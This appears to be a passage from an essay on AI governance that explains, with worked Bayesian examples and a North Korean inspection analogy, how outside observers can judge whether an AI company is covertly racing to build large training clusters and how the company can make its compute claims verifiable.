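The agency asked to visit both sites and take samples, which could have shown how much plutonium North Korea had separated. In Vienna that winter, North Korean officials discussed a visit but told the agency's director general, Hans Blix, that taking samples would not be "normal", as Blix reported to the IAEA. North Korea then refused access, saying the buildings were military installations, and rejected a formal demand for a special inspection. The agency's board endorsed Blix's request on 25 February 1993, and about two weeks later North Korea gave notice that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In September, its minister still called the dispute political and objected to the agency's insistence on inspections, according to United Nations records.

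South Africa's figures did not match exactly either, but it cooperated with the inspectors who checked them, according to von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos's *Nuclear verification in South Africa* (1995). North Korea refused the one measurement that could have resolved its discrepancy. A company does much the same when inspectors ask for its job records and it offers them another office tour instead.

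### A change of plans

In September, a hospital group offers the example company a large contract that would require it to double its cluster to 4,096 chips. The company has promised 90 days' notice before renting more chips, so it publishes the notice, the reason and a revised claim, and tells the hospitals that it can't use the extra chips until December.

An observer should become more suspicious. If 15% of benign companies and 40% of racing ones would double their compute in a given year, the notice raises a 4% suspicion to 10%. The new cluster also weakens the company's argument that it couldn't finish a run of 10^25 operations in one quarter. That was true with 2,048 chips, but with 4,096 it could finish in about 71 days. It now needs evidence of how it uses its chips as well as how many it has.

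It can ask the provider to put the new chips in small groups that lack the fast links needed for large training runs, and invite inspectors back when the chips start running. If that inspection has a likelihood ratio of 3, the suspicion returns to just under 4%.

A racing company in the same position would prefer to announce the expansion after it had begun, or to declare an emergency that made 90 days' notice impossible. It might also use a real customer as cover and train on the extra chips at night. The observer should therefore check when the provider switched on the extra chips and what share of the chips' time the hospitals used.

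Founders can prepare for changes like this by stating in advance what would cause them. Lifland distinguishes unconditional pacing from pacing that depends on a stated condition, with unplanned adjustments somewhere in between. If a company wrote in January, "We will rent more chips if customers use over 80% of our serving capacity for a month," it can show in September that the condition was met. A reason first given after the change is harder to believe, even if it is true.

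The founders might instead decide to join the race. If they give notice and say so, they have kept their promise, because they promised not to race covertly. Other labs may dislike the decision, but they will have 90 days to respond.

### A rival who won't be convinced

Suppose one rival lab was 80% sure in January that the example company was racing. With a combined ratio of 6, the lab should still be 40% sure in May, and even with the full 18 it would be 18% sure. The lab may therefore have good reason to remain unconvinced by evidence that satisfies everyone else.

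The company can ask the lab to put in writing which finding would change its mind. If the lab wants to know whether the main investor owns other chips, a neutral accountant may be able to find out for $20,000. If it wants to read the code for the company's secret algorithm, the company can offer managed access through an inspector. If no finding would change the lab's mind, the company should stop spending money on signals to that lab. The lab may have other reasons to stay suspicious, since a hidden competitor gives it an excuse to speed up.

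The lab may also want a level of proof that nobody can provide yet. Brundage and colleagues write that a very sceptical party would not rely on even their second-highest level of assurance when the stakes are very high. Neither that level nor the highest was feasible when they wrote in January 2026, and they expected each to cost several million dollars a year.

An honest company continues its programme because safety researchers, investors and other labs still use the results. A racing company may welcome the rival's stubbornness as an excuse to cancel the visits, claiming that nothing will satisfy its critics. If the example company cancels its October visit for that reason, even observers who trusted it in May should reconsider.

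### Judging the same company from outside

A safety researcher or rival who has to judge the company should begin by writing down a starting suspicion and the decision that depends on it. Otherwise it is easy to raise the standard whenever the company meets it. The judge can then make requests in this order, stopping if the answers are good enough:

1. A specific claim, and the date of the first log fingerprint. This costs the company almost nothing and shows whether it can be pinned down.
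2. A provider's statement that comes directly from the provider, with a signed list of affiliates, investors' chips and bought-in AI services.
3. The job records for one week that the judge chooses, checked against the fingerprints.
4. A scoped visit, with private interviews.
5. Evidence about whichever route to cheating the other answers leave open, most often chips that somebody else pays for.

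For each answer, the judge should note who produced the underlying data, and give little extra weight to a second document from the same source.

The meaning of a refusal depends on what the company refused. Baker and colleagues note that an inspector may presume a violation when a party will not cooperate, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation. That presumption is fair to a government that has signed a treaty accepting inspections, but the example company may have signed no such agreement, and it may refuse because it is short of money or bound by customers' confidentiality terms. A first refusal may therefore leave suspicion at only about 30%, as in the earlier audit example.

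The judge should then remove the excuse by offering to pay and to let the company shield its trade secrets. Suppose that, among companies that refused the first time, 10% of benign ones and 80% of racing ones would refuse again. A second refusal raises the judge's suspicion that the company is racing from 30% to 77%, and the judge can reasonably act as if it is until the company offers something better.

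There is also a point at which the judge should stop asking. Let *s* be the remaining suspicion, *d* the chance that another check would expose a racing company, *L* the loss that exposing it would prevent and *c* the cost of the check to both sides. Another check is worth making only if:

*s* × *d* × *L* > *c*

Suppose a visit costs $100,000 and has a 40% chance of exposing a secret project if there is one, and that discovering the project in time would save the rival $5 million. If the rival thinks there is a 20% chance of a secret project, the visit is worth $400,000, so the rival should ask for it. At 4% the visit is worth only $80,000, and the rival should stop asking, since the break-even point is 5%. If the rival expects discovery to save it $50 million instead, it should keep asking until its suspicion is below 0.5%, but it should then offer to pay for the extra visits. A check with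 the same blind spot as earlier ones has a much lower chance *d* of exposing a project, and may not be worth making even when suspicion is high.

After that, the judge can rely on the quarterly reports and the company's promise to give notice, and can reopen the case if a report is late, the company changes owners, or a former employee contradicts the claim.
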